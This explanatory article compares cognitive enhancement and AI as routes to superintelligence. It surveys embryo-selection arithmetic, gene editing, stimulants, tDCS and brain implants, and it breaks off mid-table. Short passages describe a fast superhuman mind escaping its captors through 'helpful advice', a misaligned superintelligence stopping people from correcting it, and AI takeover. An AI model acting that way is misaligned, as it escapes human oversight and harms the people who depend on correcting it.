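# Cognitive Enhancement and AI as Routes to Superintelligence, and the Case for Caution

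## What superintelligence and cognitive enhancement mean

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought. It could be a computer system, which is what most people now mean by the word, or a person, if biologists could raise human abilities far enough. Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's thinking ability above what it would otherwise have been, whether through genes, drugs, implants or tools. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and philosophers have argued about which of these routes could lead to superintelligence, how fast, and whether anyone could keep control of the result.

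### The ultraintelligent machine

The argument usually starts with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine would be better at it than any human engineer. It could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

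Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Even if a machine could design machines better than any human, each improvement could be harder than the last. An explosion requires the designers' skill to grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining improvements, and the definition alone doesn't show whether it would.

He then drew his best-known conclusion, that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. An article in Gizmodo pointed out that writers who quote the passage almost always drop this condition, along with the opening line about survival. With both restored, Good seems to have thought that humanity needed the machine and might fail to control it. The condition is also strange, because people would need the machine's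 cooperation to learn how to control it, before they had any means of securing that cooperation. Six years earlier, Good (1959) had been blunter about the stakes in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that what mattered was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

### Vinge's four routes

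Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, widened the question from machines to minds of any make. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce intelligence greater than ours:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with the people using it, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
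- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He called the arrival of such minds the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification. He thought amplification was very likely a much easier road than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Someone who builds on a working mind doesn't have to find out what a mind is and then construct one from nothing. He also thought amplification was well under way without its developers noticing. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good 1993 workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.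 His proposed projects included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and software that would make a group of people more effective than its members.

Cognitive enhancement has the advantage of starting with a working brain, but the brain wasn't designed to be modified, and the skull limits its size. Programmers can copy, pause and edit software as they please. This weakens the argument for enhancement as the faster route, because it could be easier to begin than AI and still take longer to reach superintelligence.

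Vinge had hoped that amplification would also prove safer, since people would take part in the change themselves, but by the end of his survey he could no longer say that it would. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite," and in a revised version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge made the remark himself. He reasoned that humans descend from a long line of creatures for whom competition was deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might carry less of that inheritance. He was sure only that the amplification proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options, and he did not claim that amplification is the more dangerous route.

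### Faster, more numerous or better

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster, and argued that even this would be hard to contain. A person locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly would live through a year while about half a minute passed for the captors. Over several such years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which he doubted would produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of dog life.

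The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the field most of its vocabulary. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly all fields, and counted social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity among them. The definition left open what a superintelligence would consist of, so it could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or even cultured brain tissue. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* described three forms it might take.

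A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, is a brain emulation: a detailed computer model of a particular brain that thinks as that brain did. At ten thousand times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. (The arithmetic works. Four hours at that speed hold about four and a half years of thinking without a break.)

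A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists today. Bostrom pictured a planet called MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If ten billion people yield one scientist of Newton's caliber, MegaEarth has about 700,000 of them alive at once. They would not necessarily achieve 700,000 times as much. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, reported that by his own count the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science spreads and recognizes discoveries, while others replied that earlier scientists had simply made the easy ones. The count is informal and the thread did not settle the dispute, but under either explanation MegaEarth would achieve less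 than its population suggests. MegaEarth also fits poorly with Bostrom's own 1998 definition of superintelligence, which excluded companies and the scientific community on the ground that they are not intellects, since nobody could hold a conversation with MegaEarth any more than with the scientific community.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. An elephant's brain probably has more raw computing power than a person's, yet elephants have no complex language and make few long-term plans. A quality superintelligence would exceed people in intelligence by at least as much as people exceed elephants. Vinge's "strong superhumanity" is nearly the same idea, and his "weak superhumanity" is the same as Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Bostrom expected that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the other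 two.

Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that he knew of no standard definition of superintelligence. He defined it as a system better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined. This definition is much more demanding than Bostrom's, and two people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may only be using different definitions.

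### Weak and strong enhancement

Definitions of cognitive enhancement vary just as much. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) counts any improvement to the systems people use to process information, inside or outside the head, including education, caffeine, e-mail and academic peer review. *Cognitive Enhancement* adopts the neuroscientist Martha Farah's narrower definition, which covers only medications and other brain treatments that improve normal, healthy cognition. The broad definition is more useful for comparing routes because it includes both drugs and computer programs, which can then be compared by their results.

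The size of a cognitive enhancement matters more here than the method. Weak enhancement means modest gains, while strong enhancement means a large gain in general ability, roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more. Bostrom and Roache found that biomedical techniques typically improved performance on some test task by 10 to 20 percent, and it was unclear how much of this would carry over to real work. People who learn mental techniques for memorization have improved by more than 1,000 percent at specific memorization tasks, but these techniques help with little else. A drug that slightly improved working memory might help with everything that draws on it.

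An IQ score reports where a person stands relative to everyone else. Test makers set the average at 100 and scale the scores so that one standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, equals 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, each further step up is much rarer than the one before:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
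| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | about 1 in a billion |
| 205 | 7 | about 1 in a trillion |

With about eight billion people alive, the curve predicts that about eight would score 190 or above and probably nobody would score 205. The bottom rows are pure extrapolation, because test makers calibrate their tests on a few thousand people, far too few to include anyone five standard deviations above the mean. A score of 190 therefore describes how rare a person is, and no one has measured what a mind at that level can do.

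The shape of the curve is also why even a 15-point gain would matter if everyone had it. The share of people above the old 130 mark would rise about sevenfold, and the share above the old 160 mark more than fortyfold. For a single person, the effect of strong enhancement depends on the starting point. Forty-five extra points would take someone of average ability to 145, a level that millions of people already reach. The same gain would take someone at 130 to 175, a level that perhaps twenty people reach in a country of 70 million.

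Neither of them would be a superintelligence, since neither would greatly outperform the best humans in nearly every field. But in a passage that Rufus Pollock copied into his notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the potential of biological enhancement "probably sufficient" for at least weak forms of superintelligence. He saw no reason to think evolution had produced the best possible brain. He thought humans were more likely the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization, and held their position because they got there first.

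Bostrom and Roache called IQ an imperfect measure of general ability, though they associated higher ability with better health, fewer accidents and more cooperation in experiments where each player could gain by cheating the other. IQ also leaves out much of what Bostrom (2009) meant by intelligence in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded the book, where he included creativity, social intuition and wisdom along with book-smarts. For safety, wisdom is the most worrying omission. Bostrom's book describes it as the ability to get the important things approximately right, and imagines an organization that could run most businesses and invent most technologies but collapses because it neglects a few dangers. Enhancement that raises test scores without improving wisdom could produce more people who are highly capable but neglect dangers of this kind.

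### Alignment, capability and safety

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its makers and users intend. Good's 1959 remark about giving machines the aim of serving people is an early statement of this task. A misaligned system may very competently pursue a goal that is slightly or badly different from the one its makers had in mind. People notice and fix this error in a weak system, but a superintelligence might be able to stop them from fixing it.

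Capability work is research that makes AI systems able to do more, for example through larger models, better training methods or faster chips. Safety work is research and practice that make the systems aligned, understood and correctable. The two overlap. A method for getting a model to follow instructions makes it safer in one respect, but also makes it a more useful product, which brings in money for building a more capable model.

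An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Misaligned AI is only one possible source of existential risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the danger that misaligned AI might overpower humanity, and also the danger that whoever controls a superintelligence might take over. Vinge's sinister elite was a similar danger to the second, except that its power would come from enhanced people rather than from machines it owned.

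The routes also affect one another. In The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that perhaps the most attractive path would be to enhance human cognition first and build superintelligent machines afterward. He expected this to bring the machines sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. On balance he still favored it, because more competent people would then oversee the change. Judging that trade-off requires knowing how enhanced people and intelligent machines differ in speed, scale and motives, and in how far others could still correct a mistake. It also requires knowing whether capability grows faster than the work that makes it safe. If it does, a further question is what caution would require of the companies building AI and of the people who would enhance themselves or their children.

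## Raising intelligence through genes

Bostrom saw most of the potential of biological enhancement in genetic methods. They have the largest estimated gains of any kind of cognitive enhancement, and the estimates rest on arithmetic simple enough to check. Embryo selection, which clinics can already do, would add an estimated 7 IQ points or so. Methods that nobody has yet used in people would add an estimated 50 or more, but biologists would first have to solve a problem that kills or deforms many cloned animals.

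### How a polygenic score works

Intelligence, like height, depends on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. A polygenic score predicts such a trait from their combined effects. To build one, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each place where human genomes commonly differ, they check whether people with one version do slightly better on the tests than people with the other, and weight that version by the size of the difference. To score a new genome, a program multiplies the number of copies of each version (none, one or two) by its weight and adds up the results.

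Geneticists usually judge a polygenic score by the share of the trait's variance it explains in people outside the original study. The gain from selection, however, is proportional to the correlation between score and trait, which is the square root of that share. A score that explains only 4 percent of the variance still has a correlation of 0.2 with the trait.

Correlations between genetic scores and outcomes can mislead when they come from unrelated people. If prosperous families differ genetically from poor ones for historical reasons, and also send their children to better schools, a score will partly measure the schools. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an overview of the screening companies, describes how early studies mixed up direct genetic effects with confounders of this kind. Comparing siblings helps separate them, because siblings mostly share a home and chance decides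 which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child inherits. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better, the DNA is probably responsible. Embryos from one couple are siblings too, so the correlation within families is the only one that matters to parents choosing among them.

The best published within-family result comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. Its staff built a score using, among other data, the results of 182,276 people who had taken a 13-question reasoning test for UK Biobank, a British research database. They tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings excluded from the training data. The correlation was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 within families, so the score kept most of its predictive power within families. In 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, the within-family correlation was also 0.36.

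A short test is a noisy measure of ability, which lowers the correlation. Herasight corrected for the noise and got 0.45 for the two samples combined. The correction is reasonable, since parents would be selecting for ability and not for a high score on 13 questions. But the company keeps its scoring method secret, so no outsider can rebuild the score to check the figure. One of the journal's reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless Herasight released the details, but the editors published it anyway. All the paper's authors work for Herasight and own shares in it.

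### Choosing one embryo out of ten

Embryo selection adds one decision to ordinary fertility treatment:

1. A woman takes hormones that ripen many eggs at once, and a clinic collects and fertilizes them.
2. After several days, an embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo.
3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, and a company computes a polygenic score for each embryo.
4. The parents choose which embryo to implant.

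Clinics have tested embryos for missing chromosomes and single-gene diseases for more than two decades, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. Polygenic scoring of embryos became practical only after labs could read an embryo's whole genome accurately and affordably, and after useful scores had been developed.

The average benefit follows from a short formula:

> expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws) × (correlation of score with trait among siblings) × (SD of the trait among siblings)

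The first factor describes how far the best of *n* embryos stands above the average one, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is about 1.54. The second discounts this lead because the score predicts the trait imperfectly. The third converts the result into IQ points, and it is easy to get wrong. Across the population the SD of IQ is 15 points, but siblings resemble one another. If they share half the variance, the SD among them is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. (Herasight measured its 0.45 against the spread of scores in the whole population. The spread of scores among siblings shrinks by the same factor of √0.5, so the figure can serve as the sibling correlation here.)

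With Herasight's figure, the gain is 1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6, or 7.3 IQ points. Without the correction for noise, it would be about 6. Mistakenly using the full 15 points instead of 10.6 would give a gain of more than 10.

| Embryos | Expected maximum (SD) | Gain at a correlation of 0.21 | Gain at a correlation of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
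| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 10.8 | 23.2 |

The third column uses roughly the correlation that Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) had in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, the best-known skeptical study. Their score came from a study of 234,569 people and explained 4.3 percent of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired these men's genomes at random as imaginary couples, simulated ten embryos for each couple, and found an average gain of about 3 points. With five embryos, a typical yield from one round of treatment, the average gain was about 2.5 points.

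Herasight's gain is more than twice as large, but the two results hardly conflict. "Limited utility" was a fair description of the 2019 score, and Karavani and colleagues calculated that a score explaining four times as much variance would double the gain to 6 points. Herasight's corrected score explains four to five times as much.

Other estimates differ for the same reason. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern assumed that common variants explain a third of the variance in intelligence scores, which limits the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 points. A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the ceiling at 6, because a large study of siblings found that common variants explained only 14 percent of the variance in IQ within families. But that 14 percent also comes from imperfect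 tests, and if they were as noisy as UK Biobank's, correcting for the noise would raise the ceiling to nearly 8. Herasight's online calculator gives about 7 points for the best of ten, according to a commenter at the magazine Aporia. The company's figure is therefore close to the most anyone could gain from common variants, and better polygenic scores based on those variants would add little.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over the next 50 years, with larger effects if families repeated it over several generations. A gain of seven points fits that forecast well and would not bring anyone close to superintelligence.

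Individual couples also can't count on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a case in which selection raises a child's expected IQ from 100 to 106. The child's IQ would likely fall between 88 and 125, and about one such child in four would still score below 100. They also tested selection for height, which genetic scores predict much better than IQ, in 28 real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. Random guessing would have found the tallest child in about three families, so the score helped, but not enough for parents to rely on it.

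Marketing for embryo screening tends to leave out how low the absolute odds remain. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) quotes Steve Hsu, co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a test that triples a child's chance of getting into MIT. That multiple is more plausible than it sounds, since a 7-point shift in IQ nearly triples the share of people above 130, from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 15. But about 14 in 15 would still fall below that threshold.

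The calculations optimistically assume that the couple has ten embryos to choose from and that the top-scoring one implants. They also assume European ancestry. In Herasight's American data, the score kept only 66 percent of its effect in African Americans and 59 percent in East Asian Americans, which would cut the 7 points to between 4 and 5. If clever people tend to marry each other, their embryos differ less and the gain shrinks further. Most parents also consider disease risk rather than simply choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, according to *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly. No one has yet followed a group of selected children to adulthood. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modeling.

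### Stronger methods

Selecting from more embryos won't produce strong enhancement. The table shows that going from ten embryos to a million only triples the gain, and no one can produce a million embryos. Stronger methods have to change the genomes available for selection.

Most of these proposals start with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Biologists have done this in mice and produced healthy offspring, but the methods needed tissue from the animals' ovaries or testes, and nobody has completed the process with human cells. A supply of laboratory eggs would let a couple choose among hundreds of embryos. More importantly, it would let a laboratory select embryos over many generations without waiting for anyone to grow up.

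Carl Shulman described iterated embryo selection in 2009. A laboratory would make embryos, pick the highest-scoring ones, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these into a new set of embryos. Each round would start from a higher average than the last, and several rounds would take a fraction of one human childhood. For this reason, Shulman and Bostrom thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes". The gains per round would shrink as the best variants became universal among the embryos. The encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection* describes making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle, and reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus put the first live birth from such eggs or sperm at 2033.

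Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from selected whole chromosomes. The researcher TsviBT, a leading advocate of strong genetic enhancement, estimated its power in a technical survey, *Methods for strong human germline engineering*. A man carries two copies of each chromosome. If a laboratory could build a sperm's worth of DNA from the better copy of each, chosen using a genetic score that correlates with IQ at 0.4, the child would gain about 9 IQ points. Choosing from 27 people's chromosomes and adding a round of ordinary embryo selection would raise the gain to around 50. But half of that child's genome would come from multiple donors, and nobody yet knows how to move a chromosome intact from one cell to another.

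Embryo editing changes DNA with tools such as CRISPR, which find a chosen sequence and alter it. Children have already been born from CRISPR-edited embryos, though not with edits for intelligence. Raising a trait like IQ substantially would take many edits. According to *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, nearly every known variant changes IQ by less than half a point, and an editor working on a newly fertilized egg might manage 10 or 20 changes. Even 20 perfect edits would add less than 10 points.

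Editing would do worse than that in practice, because polygenic scores often identify a region of DNA and not the variant responsible. Several neighboring variants are usually inherited together, so researchers can't easily tell which of about five affects the trait. An editor has to guess, whereas selection acts on the whole stretch of DNA, including the right variant. Editing tools also cut in the wrong places, alter adjacent letters and sometimes leave broken chromosomes rejoined incorrectly. Technicians could edit stem cells in repeated rounds, discarding damaged cells as they went, but several hundred edits at 20 per round would take more than half a year of growing cells in a dish, and the cells would pick up other damage in that time.

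### Does 10 SD of selection buy 50 IQ points?

Tsvi sums up the case for these methods in one calculation. Suppose a laboratory can produce a genome whose polygenic score for IQ is 10 SD above average. Existing scores explain more than 12 percent of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is a little over one third. The expected IQ for that genome is therefore about 3.3 SD, or 50 points, above average.

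*Science fictions are outpacing science facts* reports that published polygenic scores for IQ explain 4.9 percent of the variance. Such a score would yield 33 IQ points from the same 10 SD, and Herasight's would yield 67. Even the lowest of these gains would count as strong enhancement.

Extrapolation is a bigger weakness. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest among eight billion people is a little over 6 SD above average. Nobody has ever had a score 10 SD above average, so no study has tested whether the prediction holds there. The predicted IQ of 150, however, occurs naturally in about one person in 2,300. It is much more common than the score that predicts it because the score captures only a small part of what makes people clever. Someone with a natural IQ of 150 usually has many favorable variants and circumstances that the score misses. A person with the engineered genome would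 be about average in those, and would have to reach 150 through a more favorable set of the variants the score counts than anyone has ever had.

Whether this works depends on whether the variants' effects keep adding up. Researchers estimate each variant's effect in ordinary genomes, which carry a mix of helpful and unhelpful versions. If two variants improve the same process in the brain, the second may add little once the first is present. Such overlaps barely show in ordinary people, but a genome at 10 SD would contain nearly all of them at once. The true gain is therefore more likely to be below 50 points than above, though even a much smaller gain would still be strong enhancement. Tsvi actually wants many people at 7 SD above average in cognitive ability, which is much riskier. Both their genomes and their minds would be outside all human experience, and he warns in his own survey that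 pushing IQ too high would cause severe physiological problems.

The scores also contain an unexplained pattern. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* cites a UK Biobank analysis in which the direct effects of variants on a child's IQ correlated at −0.59 with the effects linked to the parents' copies of the same variants. Taken literally, this means that variants that make a child cleverer also make the child's parents worse at raising clever children. The essay rejects this reading and attributes the correlation to confounding that nobody yet understands. Tests on siblings remove most of the resulting danger because they isolate the direct effect, but a laboratory planning to push a score to 10 SD should know exactly what the score measures.

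### Why evolution has not done it already

Many variants affect several traits at once, so selecting for intelligence could also select for something unwanted. There is a general argument that it will, which Tsvi calls Algernon's law after *Flowers for Algernon*, a story in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man briefly brilliant. If evolution could have made some change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably didn't help our ancestors reproduce, or made them less likely to. A simple change that raises intelligence should therefore have a hidden drawback.

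There are three main ways around the law. First, conditions may have changed. The brain uses a lot of energy, and one that needed even more would have starved an ancestor but is no hardship to someone with plenty of food. Second, evolution selects for reproduction, which can conflict with what we value. It would remove a variant that made people better at mathematics but slightly less likely to have children. Third, evolution may not have had enough time. A commenter on Tsvi's overview objected that the law assumes evolution had finished, when humans may still have been getting smarter. Bostrom's guess that humans are about the stupidest species able to start a civilization is consistent with this objection.

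Another argument for polygenic selection is that it only collects variants that healthy people already carry, each with an effect so small that natural selection can hardly act on it. If these variants did serious harm, people with high scores should show it. Herasight looked for such harm across 20 psychological traits in about 6,000 American children. Children with higher scores had fewer attention problems, fewer psychotic-like symptoms, and no more autistic traits. The study compared children from different families, so part of the benefit may come from the homes in which high-scoring children grow up.

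This is good evidence for embryo selection, which moves the score by about 1 SD, but much weaker evidence for a change of 10 SD. A harmful effect of 0.02 SD for each SD of the score would be too small for a study of this size to detect, but even at 10 SD it would total only 0.2 SD, which most parents would accept. The danger is harm that grows faster than the score, or that appears only when hundreds of rare combinations occur together in one brain. No study of ordinary children could find such harm.

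Laboratories with strong selection methods could use part of their power to protect against harm. On the survey's assumptions, a laboratory that achieved 5 SD of selection could use all of it to gain 30 IQ points, or it could gain 24 points and improve three separate health traits by about half an SD each. When traits are unrelated, shifting a little selection from one to the others loses little progress on the first and gains a lot on the others. This only protects against harms that researchers have already found and can score.

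### The epigenetic problem

These methods work only if the cell can become a healthy baby. DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and sperm and eggs each have their own pattern, laid down over years as the cells develop. An embryo needs both patterns. Cells that have spent months in a dish lose some of their marks, and an ordinary body cell never had the right ones. Tsvi considers getting these marks right the main bottleneck for strong enhancement, ahead of the scores and the editing tools.

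Animals with the wrong marks can develop abnormally or die early, as cloning shows. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in the 1990s put the nuclei of 277 udder cells into eggs. Of these, 29 developed far enough to implant, and one lamb was born. An average of 42 percent of cloned calves died within 150 days of birth, and many had breathing problems or contracted tendons. In 2006 biologists fertilized mouse eggs with sperm-like cells grown from stem cells. The pups were too large or too small, and all died within five months. In 2018 a team cloned macaques using a treatment to correct some of the marks. Two monkeys cloned from fetal cells appeared healthy, but both infants cloned from an adult's cells died within two days.

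A method that fails completely is fairly safe, since no child is born. The worst method is one that works well enough to bring a sick child to term, and most of the animal experiments are at this stage. Technicians could try to avoid the problem by using DNA that already has the right marks. Chromosome selection is attractive mainly because chromosomes taken from natural sperm or early embryos would keep their marks. Iterated selection mixes segments carrying a father's marks with segments carrying a mother's, so the laboratory would have to rebuild the pattern afterward. Biologists don't yet have a complete list of the marks that a healthy embryo needs, so they would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded.

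### The time a child needs to grow up

Children enhanced as embryos must grow up before they can do research. A child conceived in 2027 would finish a doctorate in about 2055. An exceptionally gifted one might do useful research at 18, less than a decade sooner. Iterated selection would start later still. If the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells comes in 2033, as the Metaculus forecasters expected, developers would then have to make repeated selection work and show in other primates that it produces healthy offspring. Macaques take four or five years to mature, so the first strongly enhanced researchers would be unlikely to start work before the 2060s. Editing the brains of living adults would avoid the wait, but the effect would be smaller because these genes do much of their work before adulthood.

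Tsvi accepts the delay and thinks there is probably enough time before machines overtake people. One of his commenters, who researched genetic enhancement for a few years before leaving to work on AI alignment, thinks it could achieve a great deal over several generations but that there isn't time for even one. Another commenter thought there might be time for between zero and three. If the former researcher is right, the children would arrive too late to help with AI even if the score, the safe ceiling and the epigenetic marks all turned out as Tsvi hopes.

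## Drugs, brain implants and AI tools for living adults

Enhancing living adults would avoid most of the decades-long wait for enhanced children to grow up. Drugs and electrical stimulation are already available but have small effects or none. Brain implants have restored speech and computer control to people with paralysis but have not made anyone better at reasoning. AI tools improve people's work far more than any drug does, although the person contributes less of the result as the AI gets better.

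### Stimulants and modafinil

Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine raise levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, two brain chemicals that affect motivation and alertness. Doctors prescribe both mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, keeps people awake, but pharmacologists understand its mechanism less well. Some healthy students and office workers take these drugs hoping to think better.

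Any cognitive benefit that healthy adults get from drugs such as methylphenidate and modafinil is small. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 SD overall, with the largest gains in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil improved it by 0.12 SD, and dextroamphetamine had no effect. A gain of 0.21 SD means that the average person on methylphenidate does better than about 58 percent of people on a placebo. If the whole effect carried over to general intelligence, it would add about 3 IQ points, which is less than half the estimated gain from choosing the best of ten embryos, and it would last only until the drug wore off.

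A larger dose of modafinil doesn't seem to work better. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), a meta-analysis of 19 trials, reports an average effect on cognition of 0.10 SD, with no significant difference between 100 and 200 milligrams.

Stimulants may mostly make people more awake and more willing to keep going. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The scans differed in regions linked to arousal and reward, and the differences resembled the effect of sleeping longer. Attention networks showed no significant difference. Children who took a stimulant did better at school and on tests if they had ADHD, and got better grades if they slept too little. Well-rested children without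 ADHD who took one reacted about a tenth of a second faster on a memory task but were no more accurate. The study did not assign children to take stimulants, so other differences between the groups could have affected the results, but the researchers found the same main brain changes in five healthy adults they scanned on and off methylphenidate.

Most drug trials use simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a certain letter appears. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task closer to difficult work. They gave 40 adults items with different weights and values and asked them to choose the most valuable combination under a weight limit. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of items that people need a systematic approach. Each volunteer took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions, without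 knowing which was which.

The volunteers found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. They also moved more items in and out, but each move gained less value, and their final collections were worth slightly less on average. Their first attempts were more random, which suggests they were working harder but less systematically.

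People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those below average tended to rise above it. The study had 40 participants, so this reversal needs to be replicated, but it fits older experiments that Kay and colleagues cite, in which low performers gained the most from stimulants and high performers gained nothing, did worse, or wrongly believed they had improved. Drugs that work this way are especially unpromising for producing better researchers, because researchers usually start well above average.

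The drugs also have side effects. *Safety of Stimulants Across Patient Populations* (Oliva, Prudente and colleagues, 2025) found more adverse events with stimulants than with placebos across 93 randomized trials. The participants were patients, who might accept such effects in return for treatment, but a healthy person has much less to gain.

### Weak currents through the skull

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) needs only a battery-powered device and two wet sponge electrodes. An experimenter fixes one electrode over the target brain region and the other elsewhere on the head or body, then passes a weak current between them for perhaps 15 minutes. The current is supposed to make neurons under the positive electrode fire more readily. For comparison, volunteers also get a sham session in which the device turns off after 30 seconds, long enough to produce the same tingling.

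One well-known study of 20 people reported that tDCS near the back of the head increased the number of objects they could hold in visual memory. The effect was about 1 SD, several times larger than that of any drug in the meta-analyses. Jiang, Jones and von Bastian (2024), in *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity*, repeated the experiment with 48 people and twice as many trials per condition. They published their predictions and methods in advance and found no benefit at any level of difficulty. Small studies often exaggerate effects because, with only 20 volunteers, a result has to be very large to count as statistically significant.

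Other tests of electrical brain stimulation have also found no reliable benefit. *Anodal tDCS and High-Frequency tRNS Targeting the Occipitotemporal Cortex* describes two experiments, with 53 and 39 volunteers, that failed to reproduce earlier reports of improved face perception. In *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation for recall, attention control*, alternating current had no reliable effect on three working-memory tasks. A 2026 review, *Sex Does Matter!*, cites an analysis of tDCS studies on cognition and working memory that found "minimal to no evidential value" in them.

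The best remaining case is for combining stimulation with practice. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials in which everyone did the same mental training with either real or sham tDCS. Real stimulation added 0.19 SD. The benefit was clear on the tasks people had practiced, but smaller and not statistically significant on other memory tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task wasn't significant either, so some wider benefit is possible, though it would be no larger than the effect of methylphenidate.

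### What brain implants can read and write

Neurons produce tiny changes in voltage when they fire, and electrodes implanted in the brain can record these changes from much closer than electrodes on the scalp. Researchers ask a person to try to move a hand or say a word, and software learns which patterns of activity go with each attempt. The software can then turn new activity into cursor movements or speech.

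An electrode writes to the brain by delivering a small pulse of current, which makes nearby neurons fire. This is much cruder than reading, because a pulse usually activates many neurons together, including ones that would not normally fire at the same time. Some devices can both read and write. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient who received an implant from the German company Cortec that stimulated his brain to help him recover movement, and who later used the same hardware to control a computer.

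Three American companies have the best-known implants for communication and computer control:

| Implant | Position of the electrodes | Recording channels | People with the implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | in the brain, on flexible threads | 1,024 | more than 30 |
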